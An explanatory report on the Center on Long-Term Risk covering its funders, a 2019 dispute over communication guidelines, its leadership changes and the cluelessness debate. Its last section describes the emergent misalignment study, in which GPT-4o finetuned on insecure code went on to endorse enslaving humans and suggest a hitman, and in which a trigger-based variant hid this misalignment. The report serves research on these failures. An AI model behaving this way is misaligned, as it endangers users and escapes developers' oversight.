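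## Who paid for the work, and how far did funders shape it?

Since it became an independent charity, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has relied mainly on grants from other organisations. In October 2026 it named four institutional donors: Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Community Foundation Ireland. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported CLR's former parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), as did a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR).

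CLR lists individual donors too, but their direct gifts have been small. Grants made up more than 99% of the charity's income in 2023, according to its audited accounts (*Annual report and financial statements*, 2023). Other donations came to £8,904, plus £2,207 in reclaimed tax. Individuals probably gave more, because donors in several countries could support CLR through EAF or the platform Giving What We Can, and that money may appear in the accounts as a grant.

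The amounts in the table below are hard to compare from year to year because EAF's budgets for 2019 and 2020 also covered its other projects, while the later figures are for the English charity alone. The table has no row for 2018, the first year without separate accounts for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), as CLR was then called.

| Period | Budget or spending | Income or fundraising goal |
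|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EAF budget of $925,000 | $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, spread over two years |
| 2020 | EAF budget of $994,000 | Goal of $185,000, or ideally $700,000 |
| July 2021 to December 2022 | CLR spent £1.72 million | CLR received £3.38 million |
| 2023 | CLR spent £2.01 million | CLR received £3.04 million, after setting a minimum goal of $750,000 |
| 2024 | Budget of between £2.1 million and £2.8 million | Goal of $770,000 |
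| 2026 | Not stated in the fundraiser | Goal of $400,000 |

The range for 2024 comes from an inconsistency in the accounts. The trustees wanted CLR to hold at least three months' expenses in its own bank accounts. They put this at £532,000, which implies an annual budget of about £2.1 million. They also wanted at least six months' expenses including money others had promised. They put that at £1.41 million, which implies £2.8 million a year. They based both targets on the 2024 budget and did not explain the difference.

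### Funders with close ties to CLR

CLR advised one of its funders, CERR, so some of the influence ran from CLR to the funder. It began this work when CERR was a new nonprofit, in the period covered by *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021), and later wrote that its advice had helped the field of cooperative AI grow.

In the 2023 accounts, CLR's trustees reported an "affiliation" with Polaris Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that funded CLR and had taken its advice on grants. By October 2026, CLR's list of donors included Macroscopic Ventures but neither CERR nor Polaris. The three names probably refer to the same organisation, since they appear one after another in CLR's records and CLR advised both CERR and Polaris. CLR does not confirm this in its accounts or on its transparency page.

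Charities in England must disclose dealings with related parties, such as trustees and organisations that trustees control. Related parties gave CLR £2.73 million (81% of its income) in its first accounting period and £1.63 million (54%) in 2023. The trustees did not name these donors, but Polaris and EAF are the most likely because the trustees described close links with both.

Jonas Vollmer, formerly of EAF, is a CLR trustee, and Ruairi Donnelly chaired the board from July 2021 until July 2023. The accounts do not record a role at Polaris for either man, so they do not establish that Vollmer co-founded it.

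Donors who know an organisation well can judge unusual research that outsiders might dismiss, and they may keep giving through a bad year. But they also tend to share the organisation's assumptions, so their money is weaker evidence of good research than a sceptical stranger's grant would be. The trustees stated that a conflict of interest policy covers all of CLR's decisions.

### The shortfall of late 2022

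In the *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser*, which Stefan Torges posted on 8 December 2022, CLR said it was short of money. It had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff had taken voluntary pay cuts. These cuts left CLR with enough money to operate for six months without new income.

CLR gave the cause only as "recent events". The most likely explanation is the collapse four weeks earlier of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become a major funder of effective altruism. CLR did not name FTX or say whose money it had been expecting.

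The minimum goal was $750,000, which would let CLR operate for nine months and give it time to seek a large grant in the first half of 2023. The main goal was $2.17 million, enough to operate for twelve months and reverse some of the cuts. If it raised more, CLR hoped to fund fifteen months and enlarge the team slightly.

These goals give a rough idea of the budget. If three extra months cost $750,000, the reduced budget was about $3 million a year and the original one about $4.3 million. Six months' funding would be $1.5 million, and adding the main goal gives almost $3.7 million for twelve months. That is about halfway between the two budgets, which fits CLR's plan to reverse only some of the cuts.

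CLR's office was also expensive. The building improvements in its accounts had cost about £560,000 by the end of 2022, when it had £914,356 in the bank. Rent and maintenance cost £441,025 in 2023, more than a fifth of all spending. CLR then decided to leave the office at the end of 2024, so it had to write off the improvements sooner than planned.

The Center on Long-Term Risk had warned that it would have to scale back its plans to expand community building unless it could hire more staff. It could run its introductory course on s-risks and its summer research fellowship again only if it raised enough money. Both went ahead in 2023. The course had 24 participants, up from 14 the year before, and the fellowship had ten fellows, up from nine.

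CLR described its 2023 budget as significantly smaller than its 2022 budget, but its actual spending hardly changed. Excluding depreciation, it spent about £1.7 million both in 2023 and in its first accounting period. That period lasted 18 months, but CLR's operations moved to the charity only at the end of 2021, so the two figures are roughly comparable. The cuts therefore seem to have cancelled planned growth more than they reduced existing work.

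The emergency was over within a year. CLR's fundraising page, *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022), marks the appeal as successfully completed, with 19 supporters. In 2023 CLR received about £1 million more than it spent, and its bank balance rose to £2.07 million. It also became less dependent on its closest associates, as income other than the disclosed related-party gifts more than doubled, from about £640,000 in the first accounting period to £1.41 million.

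Clifton set a goal of $770,000 for the 2024 budget, about the same as the emergency minimum. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, CLR set a lower goal of $400,000 for 2026, this time to expand its staff while keeping twelve months' expenses in reserve. It wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, and to pay for experiments that need a lot of computing power.

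The 2022 appeal had sought almost twice as much just to keep CLR running for nine months instead of six. CLR was evidently in a safer position by the end of 2025. Neither goal was its whole budget, so the smaller one does not show that the organisation had shrunk. By then CLR also had grants for particular projects, including support from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute for research on what kinds of training might make AI systems spiteful.

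### The guidelines and the Open Philanthropy grant

Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) led to a dispute over whether money had influenced what people wrote about the future. The grant, awarded in July, was for $1 million over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*. The $500,000 a year equalled half of EAF's 2020 budget. Nick Beckstead, one of the two staff members who investigated the grant, had recently written communication guidelines to accompany EAF's own.

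EAF's guidelines date from March 2019, four months before the grant. In the version of 10 September, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, explained that they were worried about three beliefs in combination:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- People should do whatever they think has the best consequences, even if almost everyone else objects.
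- People should take their ideas literally and act on them in unconventional ways.

Someone who held all three beliefs might try to cause human extinction, or obstruct people working to prevent it. EAF already argued against the second belief and thought the third was too central to effective altruism to discourage, so it wanted less public advocacy of the first. EAF also argued that any attempt to cause extinction would probably fail and increase suffering, and would shut people who care about s-risks out of work on AI alignment.

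The guidelines applied to all public communication, including personal blogs and academic papers. EAF recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". It said writers who still wanted to discuss that question should "go beyond academic norms" in presenting the best arguments against their own position, and it suggested works they might cite, including Beckstead's doctoral thesis. It also wanted writers to promote compromise and use vivid descriptions of suffering only where essential.

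Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) addressed writers on the other side. He asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a very bad future, perhaps with great suffering. He also asked them to point out when an argument assumed that future lives would be good on average, and to consider asking Vollmer or Gloor to comment on major works. His last request, which he noted was especially important to EAF, was to discuss ways to prevent astronomical harms where this seemed helpful and the audience was receptive.

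Open Philanthropy endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, as did 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, among others. Under both documents, writers were to put honesty or truth before cooperation if they conflicted.

Beckstead's concession was to ask people to mention dangers that most of them already thought would be terrible, while EAF's was to ask people to say less about a belief that some of them held and to give more room to their opponents' arguments. EAF pointed out that most researchers who focus on suffering expected, on empirical grounds, that the future would be very good, so many of them had no pessimistic forecast to hold back. Writers who did have one were still being asked to say less about it.

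### Knutsson's criticism

Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher and by then a doctoral student in Stockholm, made the most detailed criticism. Knutsson (2019) argued that the guidelines and the grant together looked like an arrangement to silence certain ideas in ethics. He objected that people were using money and connections behind the scenes to influence academic debate. He did not accuse EAF's staff of bad intentions, and called Torges a nice person who wanted to help those who suffer.

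Torges sent Knutsson both documents on 18 July 2019 and described them as a "coordinated effort". He wrote that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", but that EAF's concerns would get more attention in texts with more readers. EAF had already commented on material by 80,000 Hours and on a book Ord was writing, and Beckstead had invited people to EAF's research retreat in May. Torges expected both sides to gain.

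If Knutsson quoted the message accurately, EAF intended to say less in public about pessimistic views and expected something in return. The message does not show that the grant was part of the exchange.

Knutsson's evidence about the money comes mainly from conversations. He wrote that EAF had told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. From another conversation with an EAF manager, he gathered that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written the guidelines. Nobody else confirms either conversation in the documents he published.

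Knutsson also gave examples of pressure on particular texts. His paper "The World Destruction Argument" responds to a common objection to negative utilitarianism, that it would favour destroying the world to end suffering. Knutsson argued that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it could require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. After a journal had accepted the paper, Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue the matter.

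EAF's guidelines link to this paper, apparently as an example of writing that draws attention to the option of destroying the world. The guidelines encouraged authors to reconsider publishing a text if such ideas were central to it. Torges's question therefore carried more weight than a casual editorial suggestion, even though the paper was published as Knutsson wanted.

In a second case, Torges contacted a philosophy professor who was due to argue at a seminar that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges told the professor. In a third case, Vollmer told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from posting about the paper online if the post had used the phrase "world destruction".

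Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Beckstead and his colleagues had promoted utilitarian ideas, which critics have long accused of justifying killing if it leads to better results. Knutsson thought that if the guidelines were only about violence, they should have worried as much about their own writings. This is a reasonable objection to EAF's focus on pessimism, but both documents also warned against naive consequentialism in general and condemned violence in almost identical words. Beckstead's guidelines therefore covered part of the danger that Knutsson thought Beckstead was ignoring.

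On 29 July, Knutsson proposed that FRI remove him from its website, and it did. He published his criticism in October and then asked EAF and Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. In a separate account of the exchange, Knutsson (2019) writes that Torges first replied that he could not share more information, and then that EAF did not want to discuss the issue further. Open Philanthropy referred him to its grant page.

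On that page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work because speculative research on suffering could do harm if communicated carelessly. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, said on its own version of the page that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". The funder therefore wanted to influence how EAF presented its ideas, and said so publicly. Neither statement mentions the guidelines or makes them a condition of the grant.

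EAF wrote in its guidelines that Beckstead had worked out their examples of serious violations of ordinary morality. He therefore contributed to the text while he was, or was about to become, an investigator of the grant. This does not show that he asked for the passage on pessimism or suggested his own thesis as a source. Knutsson thought EAF had softened the text after he criticised the July version, which EAF would not share with him.

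### EAF's replies

In its plans for 2020, EAF described the guidelines as part of several years' work to bring people concerned with s-risks closer to people concerned with extinction. It wrote that the two groups had hardly worked together until 2018 and its research had received less attention as a result. After seeking feedback, it had decided to do less public advocacy about morality and more research, which it considered more urgent anyway. By this account, EAF had begun to change course before Open Philanthropy's grant.

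EAF also expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. The guidelines listed "increased access to large donors" among the benefits of cooperation. The hope of funding was therefore one of EAF's reasons for the guidelines, along with preventing violence and gaining the help of other researchers. It is not known whether EAF would have written them without that hope.

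EAF released both sets of guidelines when it published those plans in December 2019. It admitted that it should have asked for comments more systematically and published the full text sooner, since some people in its network were unhappy with the result.

One reader thought the exchange was still lopsided, because it required people with suffering-focused views to undermine their own position. EAF replied that the two documents made fairly similar recommendations and that balanced arguments would persuade more people. Most of the feedback to EAF was positive. It promised to review the guidelines at the end of 2020 and to change or even abandon them if they worked badly.

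The review was delayed into 2021. CLR reported in *CLR's Annual Report 2021* that, after talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, it had extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. It had been unable to put as much effort into the project as it wanted, and planned to do more that year. The guidelines were open to revision, as EAF had promised, but CLR discussed their future with Open Philanthropy, a funder that had endorsed the other half of the arrangement.

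At the end of 2022, CLR wrote that it was careful about how it communicated about s-risks, and that this limited how it could do outreach. It did not attribute this caution to the guidelines or to any funder. The caution may have come from CLR's own worry about publicity, which kept much of its research unpublished. CLR had been in touch with more than 150 potential contributors in 2022, and guessed that five to ten of them could become really valuable members of its community.

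## Who led the organisation, and why did its director step down in 2025?

In January 2025 Jesse Clifton announced that he was stepping down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He had concluded that nobody could tell whether work on s-risks reduced suffering overall. Clifton had guided CLR's research for about five years but had been executive director for only 17 months.

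### From two directors to a group of lead researchers

Jonas Vollmer had run EAF with Stefan Torges. He left CLR in June 2020, three months after writing the announcement of its new name. According to an older CLR team page, he went to run Effective Altruism Funds, which pool donations and let specialists choose the grants.

That December, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) told supporters that it was trying out an unnamed new director and would soon finish the evaluation. The trial apparently did not lead to a permanent appointment. In its review of 2021, the Center mentioned no director and reported that it had moved towards giving "wide-ranging authority and responsibility" to a group of lead researchers.

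The lead researchers were Clifton, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo. They set their own priorities and those of anyone working under them. Clifton had a team, Kokotajlo had a research assistant and Cooper worked alone. CLR hoped this structure would help it grow. It had the equivalent of about 14 full-time staff at the end of 2021, up from about 10 a year earlier.

Kokotajlo moved to OpenAI in 2022. The *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser* dates his departure to early 2022 in one place and to the middle of the year in another. He explained there that he had mostly been forecasting AI progress, and that this was easier to do inside an AI company. He had been very happy at CLR and thought he might return one day. He continued to mentor CLR's summer fellows and later became an adviser.

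CLR had a single leader again from August 2023, when Clifton became executive director and Cooper stopped being a lead researcher, according to its 2023 accounts.

| Period | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Late 2018 to June 2020 | Vollmer and Torges, co-executive directors of EAF |
| Late 2020 | An unnamed director on trial |
| 2021 to August 2023 | Clifton, Cooper and, until 2022, Kokotajlo as lead researchers |
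| August 2023 to January 2025 | Clifton, executive director |
| January to August 2025 | Tristan Cook, managing director, and Mia Taylor, interim research director |
| Since September 2025 | Cook, managing director |

The people in charge of operations also changed several times. Chief operating officer Alfredo Parra left CLR in 2020, as did Daniel Kestenholz, a part-time analyst who later became EAF's liquidator. Torges and Amrit Sidhu-Brar took over their work. Torges resigned as director of operations in June 2023 and became a trustee the next month. Sidhu-Brar held the post until June 2024, when Harry Day succeeded him. Throughout 2025 CLR had a part-time chief operating officer, Abraham Rowe, who had held the same position at Rethink Priorities, another research organisation.

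CLR also had ties to the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation that has published work by CLR trustee Tobias Baumann. Winston Oswald-Drummond worked there before becoming CLR's community manager.

### Hiring from the summer fellowship

CLR found many of its researchers through its summer research fellowship, in which people spend two or three months on a project with a mentor. It received 67 applications for the first fellowship in 2020 and made 11 offers, all of which were accepted. At least four of the fellows (Cooper, Julian Stastny, Alex Lyzhov and Jia Yuan Loke) were then among the six people who joined CLR's research team that year.

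Anthony DiGiovanni, another fellow from 2020, first received a grant from CLR's fund and joined the staff later. Three more fellows took permanent positions in 2021. The lists of past fellows on the Center on Long-Term Risk team page include most of the people involved in the events of 2025:

| Name | Year of fellowship | Later position at CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 2020 | Lead researcher |
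| Anthony DiGiovanni | 2020 | Research lead |
| Nicolas Macé | 2021 | Conceptual researcher |
| Tristan Cook | 2021 | Managing director |
| Mia Taylor | 2022 | Interim research director |
| Niels Warncke | 2024 | Leader of empirical research |
| Daniel Tan | 2025 | Empirical researcher |

The older team page, which must date from between August 2023 and June 2024, lists eight researchers besides Clifton. Five of them were former fellows.

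Hiring this way let CLR see people's work before offering them a permanent job. It also meant that many of its researchers had learned about s-risks from their future colleagues, which could have made them think alike, but former fellows were on both sides of the disagreement in 2025. DiGiovanni and Macé came to share Clifton's doubts, while Cook and Taylor took over from him.

### Clifton's resignation

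Clifton (2025) wrote in his announcement that he had become convinced, over about a year, that we are "clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks. The sign is whether an effort lowers or raises total suffering on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. He thought there was no good reason to expect CLR's work to do more good than harm, or the reverse. He did not claim that it did harm or had no effect.

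He also thought this was plausibly true of all attempts to increase total welfare. The three members of CLR's conceptual research team, DiGiovanni, Macé and Anni Leskelä, had come to a similar view. The rest of the staff and the board had not, and still supported CLR's existing priorities. Clifton concluded that it made no sense for him to lead the organisation.

These doubts went back to at least 2021, when some staff began studying decisions under deep uncertainty. CLR still counted indirect measures, such as more research, among its best ideas at the time, but Clifton came to doubt that even these could be justified by their effects on suffering.

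Clifton temporarily split his time between CLR, where he helped with the handover, and Polaris Ventures, one of CLR's funders. At Polaris he would lead animal welfare grantmaking and help with AI-related grants. Polaris was starting a small animal welfare programme to spread its money across different views of what matters, and had not adopted Clifton's views on cluelessness.

Clifton thought animal welfare work was more likely than his previous work to be right by his own values, but he was "not confident" that it avoided the problem of cluelessness. For six years he had believed that reducing s-risks was the most important thing in the world, and he wrote that he had changed his mind with "no small sense of loss". He still wanted people working on s-risks to succeed by their own standards and planned to stay part of their community.

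### How the argument for cluelessness works

DiGiovanni gives the fullest version of the argument, which may differ in places from the reasoning that persuaded Clifton. DiGiovanni (2025) began a series of posts on the subject on 2 June 2025 with *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. He recommends "Winning isn't enough", a post whose first author is Clifton, as background to the series. A year later, DiGiovanni (2026) reduced the argument to three premises in *Cluelessness*.

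The argument concerns impartial altruists, people who want to choose actions by their consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. For example, suppose researchers have found a way for AI systems to prove to one another that they will keep their commitments. Publishing the method might prevent a catastrophic conflict by helping two systems reach a deal they can both trust, but it might also cause one by making a threat believable. Clifton had warned of this danger in his 2020 research agenda.

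DiGiovanni's normative premise is that publishing research on cooperation is justified only if the researchers have grounds for expecting that an ideal reasoner, with the same evidence but able to consider every possible consequence, would judge publishing better than not publishing. It isn't enough that such research usually seems good. DiGiovanni and Clifton both acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what it means to have expectations about such a reasoner's judgement.

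The conceptual premise is that people cannot form these expectations if they understand the consequences too vaguely. Suppose the evidence suggests that publishing would prevent a catastrophic conflict in 1 to 4 of every 10,000 possible futures and cause one in 1 to 3 of every 10,000. The net effect could then be anything from 2 more conflicts (1 prevented, 3 caused) to 3 fewer (4 prevented, 1 caused).

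One could take the middle of each range, 2.5 and 2, and publish for an expected gain of 0.5. DiGiovanni would object that this is arbitrary, because the evidence does not support the middle numbers any better than the others. Someone who chose 2 and 3 instead would have an equally good reason not to publish. With a fair coin, by contrast, the evidence does support one particular probability.

Philosophers call options like publishing and not publishing incomparable, rather than equally good. If they were equally good, any small advantage would decide the matter. But suppose the method also had a guaranteed benefit worth half a conflict prevented in every 10,000 futures. The net effect would then range from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 3.5, and the researchers would still not know what to do.

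The empirical premise is that people's understanding of real choices is this vague once they count all the consequences. This is partly because they can only describe the future in broad categories, such as "AI systems take over", which covers futures with very different amounts of suffering. There are also possibilities that have not occurred to anyone. Publishing the method might change which company leads in AI, or have effects nobody can name, and either could widen the range of estimates.

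DiGiovanni also points out that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether something was beneficial, and he expects that more remain undiscovered. He thinks people can trust their intuitions when they understand well how an action works and have often succeeded in similar situations. Neither is true of attempts to influence space settlement or the behaviour of superintelligent AI.

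If all three premises are true, nobody can justify choosing one action over another by their total consequences. Keeping their method secret doesn't exempt the researchers, since secrecy also has consequences. The conclusion applies even to giving a child a malaria net, because saving a life affects who is born later and much else. DiGiovanni's claim is much broader than the one that led Clifton to resign, which was specifically about s-risks.

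DiGiovanni thinks people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate that do not depend on adding up every consequence, so he does not conclude that nothing matters. He also thinks that with much more evidence and better models of the universe, people might eventually be able to compare some actions, though he expects this to be very hard.

### What critics and colleagues replied

Cook and Taylor answered Clifton in the same announcement. They agreed that the long-term consequences of an action are hard to predict and that people are probably unaware of many important considerations. They added that this is especially true of s-risks because the outcomes are so unlikely. If an intervention prevents a disaster in only one future in 10,000, a small side effect elsewhere may outweigh that benefit.

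They nevertheless remained convinced that CLR should continue, and promised to take these problems into account when they revised its strategy. They did not explain which step of the argument they rejected. This matters because, as DiGiovanni points out, each way of rejecting the argument recommends different work:

- People who think they may set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably work on problems of the present and near future.
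- People who trust their best guesses should take as many unusual considerations into account as they can, and not ignore them.
- People who accept most of the argument but think some cautious actions escape it should take those actions, such as saving money until they know more.

Setting some consequences aside is one way cluelessness could lead someone to work on animal welfare, Clifton's new field. An animal charity can point to animals whose lives it improves now, while most of what CLR hopes to achieve lies in the distant future.

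Some readers of Clifton's announcement were sad to see him go, and one called his departure a "huge loss" for AI safety. Another rejected cluelessness, arguing that people have negligible influence on the distant future and so need only consider roughly the next hundred years. That argument wouldn't help CLR much, because it implies that people can barely reduce s-risks in the distant future.

Other critics also answered DiGiovanni's series, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that people have to choose even when they feel unable to give exact numbers. In his example, someone forced at gunpoint to name a particular minute would name one as well as they could, however uncomfortable it felt. DiGiovanni accepts that people must choose, but not that this gives them an impartial reason for their choice. He objects to exact numbers because they are arbitrary,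 not because they are uncomfortable.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that people who find options incomparable can lose money. Suppose someone cannot compare prizes A and B, and holds prize A plus £1. They might swap it for B, which they do not consider worse, and then swap B for A alone, losing £1 through two swaps that each seemed acceptable. DiGiovanni replies that this happens only if people ignore their earlier choices. Someone who remembers starting with A plus £1 can refuse the last swap.

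William MacAskill replies that unknown effects cancel out. Almost any action changes which people are born, so it could do great harm, but it could do just as much unexpected good. In the example, the researchers could then ignore any effects they had failed to think of. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance exactly. If people discover a new effect, they should also revise their beliefs about the effects that remain unknown, which then no longer cancel out.

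A commenter, Robi Rahman, saw this as good news. He argued that if new discoveries show which way people's estimates are wrong, people should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, and that the overall correction is ambiguous.

Cancellation alone wouldn't settle whether to publish, because the known effects still range from a loss of 2 to a gain of 3. The researchers would also need a reason to choose one estimate within that range, or a rule for deciding without one. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* suggests a rule that is less demanding than requiring one action to be better on every reasonable estimate. Such a rule might slightly favour publishing, since more of the range lies above zero than below. DiGiovanni rejects turning a range into a single verdict like this.

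The most important reply for CLR is that people's intuitions about the long-term future may be slightly better than chance. An organisation does not need to be right often if the stakes are high enough. In DiGiovanni's summary, a critic he calls Lewis argues that forecasters beat chance even on hard geopolitical questions, and that judging which actions are good for the world is a similar task. Another commenter, Magnus, thought that some rules of thumb might be slightly better than others. DiGiovanni answered that he did not think "slightly better in expectation" made sense here, for reasons he had given in the series.

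DiGiovanni counts the forecasting record as weak evidence in favour of such intuitions. But he notes that people tend to think of some possibilities more readily than others, for example because they find them interesting, and he thinks it is unclear how to weigh these points. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes, because they find out within months or years whether they were right about an election or a war. Nobody has ever found out whether an attempt to prevent an s-risk succeeded, so the comparison with forecasting is weaker than it looks.

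Some philosophers, including Richard Yetter Chappell and Andreas Mogensen, think some actions are obviously better for the world than others, so a theory that implies otherwise must contain an error. DiGiovanni replies that people cannot see which action has the better total consequences without adding up those consequences. This reply is convincing for a complicated intervention against s-risks, but harder to accept for the malaria net. Many people will be more confident that giving the net is better than they are of any of the three premises.

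DiGiovanni thinks that even promoting wisdom and cooperation could backfire, for instance through commitment races between AI systems. Elias Schmied, another commenter, doubted that such dangers could outweigh benefits that seem so likely. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) shows that the organisation takes these dangers seriously. Its staff have studied when promoting safe Pareto improvements (bargaining methods that leave no party worse off) might make AI systems less likely to use them.

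DiGiovanni is still looking for objections. In June 2026 the EA Forum announced a competition for critiques of his series, and in *AMA*, Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026) invited readers to ask him questions in July. He says he is "relatively confused" about the normative premise and about why people should not simply act on their best guess, and he expects criticism of these points to be the most useful.

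DiGiovanni also stayed at CLR, where he now leads research on safe Pareto improvements. His summary describes someone who has no idea whether an ideal reasoner would favour work on AI risk, but who does that work because nobody has suggested anything better. DiGiovanni thinks this attitude at least leaves people open to a better idea, but he doesn't say whether it is his own reason for staying.

### Taylor's departure and the new board

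Taylor had taken the job provisionally, planning to spend four months exploring other options before deciding whether to commit for longer. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced that she would leave at the end of August to become a researcher at Forethought. She had concluded that she could do more good by working on other longtermist priorities, largely because, according to the update, she does not hold suffering-focused ethical views.

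CLR lost two research leaders within eight months, for unrelated reasons. Clifton doubted that anyone could know how to reduce s-risks, while Taylor gave suffering less priority than CLR does. Her case also shows a limit to the idea that people with many different values can support work on s-risks. They may agree that it is worthwhile but still find something else more important, especially if they value future happiness as much as preventing future suffering.

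CLR did not appoint another research director that year. Cook remained managing director, and Warncke led the empirical research. Cook had moved from research to leading the community team, where he oversaw a redesign of CLR's introductory courses. The departures of 2024 and 2025 significantly affected that team's work, and CLR reduced its community building to the essential programmes.

Of the 12 core staff on CLR's older team page, only Cook, DiGiovanni, Maxime Riché and Paul Knott were still on the staff in November 2026. Leskelä and Macé, who had shared Clifton's doubts, were no longer listed. CLR has not published their reasons for leaving, and cluelessness may not have been the cause.

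CLR's unpaid trustees choose its leaders, settle its most serious internal disputes and elect new trustees. In 2021 the staff generally thought the board did its job well but disagreed about how it had handled one incident. CLR adopted two new policies that year after an incident involving staff, possibly the same one.

In November 2025 the board had the same five members as in July 2023, according to a copy of the Center on Long-Term Risk's transparency page. By November 2026, Clifton and Taylor had joined the board and Vollmer had left to become an adviser. CLR did not explain these changes.

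Clifton and Taylor now help to oversee CLR as trustees, although both stopped leading it because they fundamentally disagreed with its approach. Both had said they wanted to stay involved, and the charity's legal purposes, which concern education about new technologies, do not require trustees to hold any particular view about suffering. Trustees who doubt CLR's assumptions may also be more willing to question its plans.

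Vollmer co-founded and co-led Macroscopic Ventures, which gives money to CLR, so his departure removed one potential conflict of interest. But when Clifton stepped down in 2025, he went to work for Polaris, which is probably the same funder under an earlier name. If he still works there, the connection remains and the new board is no more independent of CLR's funders than the old one.

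## What has the organisation worked on since the change of leadership?

For 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to put most of its research effort into experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its *2025 Plans* explained that many promising measures against s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers. CLR wanted to build expertise and working relationships with these groups, and hoped to become known as a leader in one relevant area by the end of the year. Its earlier research on conflict had often failed to reach its intended audience.

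The staff considered three areas. The first was how models acquire stable characters, or personas. The second was how models behave in long negotiations with each other, where they might drift into situations that their safety training never covered. The third was how to get future AI assistants to help with strategic research, which the staff expected AI companies to neglect. CLR chose personas, although negotiation was the closest to Clifton's research agenda.

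CLR also hoped to hire three researchers in 2025. In its review of that year, it named only one, Daniel Tan, a former summer fellow.

### Strategic readiness

CLR's conceptual researchers worked on "strategic readiness", the study of when and how an intervention robustly reduces s-risks. An intervention is robust if it still looks beneficial after allowing for deep uncertainty about the long-term future. Many obvious measures are not robust because they can backfire. For example, a company that trained its AI to demand less in negotiations might prevent some conflicts but make the AI easier to exploit.

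The researchers used short-range forecasts of AI progress, scenarios and models of an intervention's effects to work out which conditions should be met before anyone acts. In mid-2025 Taylor described this work mainly as support for the experiments. Its aim was to ensure that measures against traits such as spite would not make things worse.

A test for robust interventions is useful only if people can tell which interventions pass it, and Clifton had come to doubt that they could. CLR left much of the work unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it found any interventions that pass.

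CLR wanted to hire a researcher for strategic readiness in 2026. But its *Summer Update 2026*, published in July, described CLR's research as just two streams, one on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and did not mention strategic readiness.

### How narrow training can produce a malicious character

Language models first learn from large amounts of text, in which some traits tend to occur together. A character who secretly sabotages a colleague's work, for instance, is also likely to lie. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, by Niels Warncke, loosely defines a persona as a collection of propensities that are correlated in this way. If later training reinforces only one of them, the model may begin to show the others too.

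The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 paper on "emergent misalignment". Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, wrote it with Tan, Warncke and five others. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, known as finetuning, on about 6,000 programming tasks. The sample answers contained security holes and no warning to the user about them.

The original model hardly ever wrote insecure code, while the finetuned one did so more than 80% of the time, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report. The researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of the finetuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning they went against its developers' aims, while none of the original model's were. The finetuned model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring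 a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Colombian report.

The abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes two further tests. In one, the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This prevented the broader misalignment, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something from deceiving the user. In the other, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger was present. The model then became misaligned only with the trigger, so developers who did not know about the trigger could miss the problem.

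CLR played an important part in this work but did not run it alone. Betley led the study, and Taylor described Warncke as "a lead author". Tan became a CLR fellow only in the summer of 2025, and another author, Martín Soto, had been a fellow in 2023. Warncke presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and the journal *Nature* published a later version in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, another large AI company, did follow-up research, so CLR became better known among the people it wanted to reach.

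The finetuned models sometimes behaved normally, and the researchers could not fully explain why the effect occurs. Josep Curto, an academic in Catalonia who was not involved, told reporters that small models barely change, while more powerful ones extend the malicious behaviour to deception or domination. If that pattern continues, the problem could get worse as AI improves.

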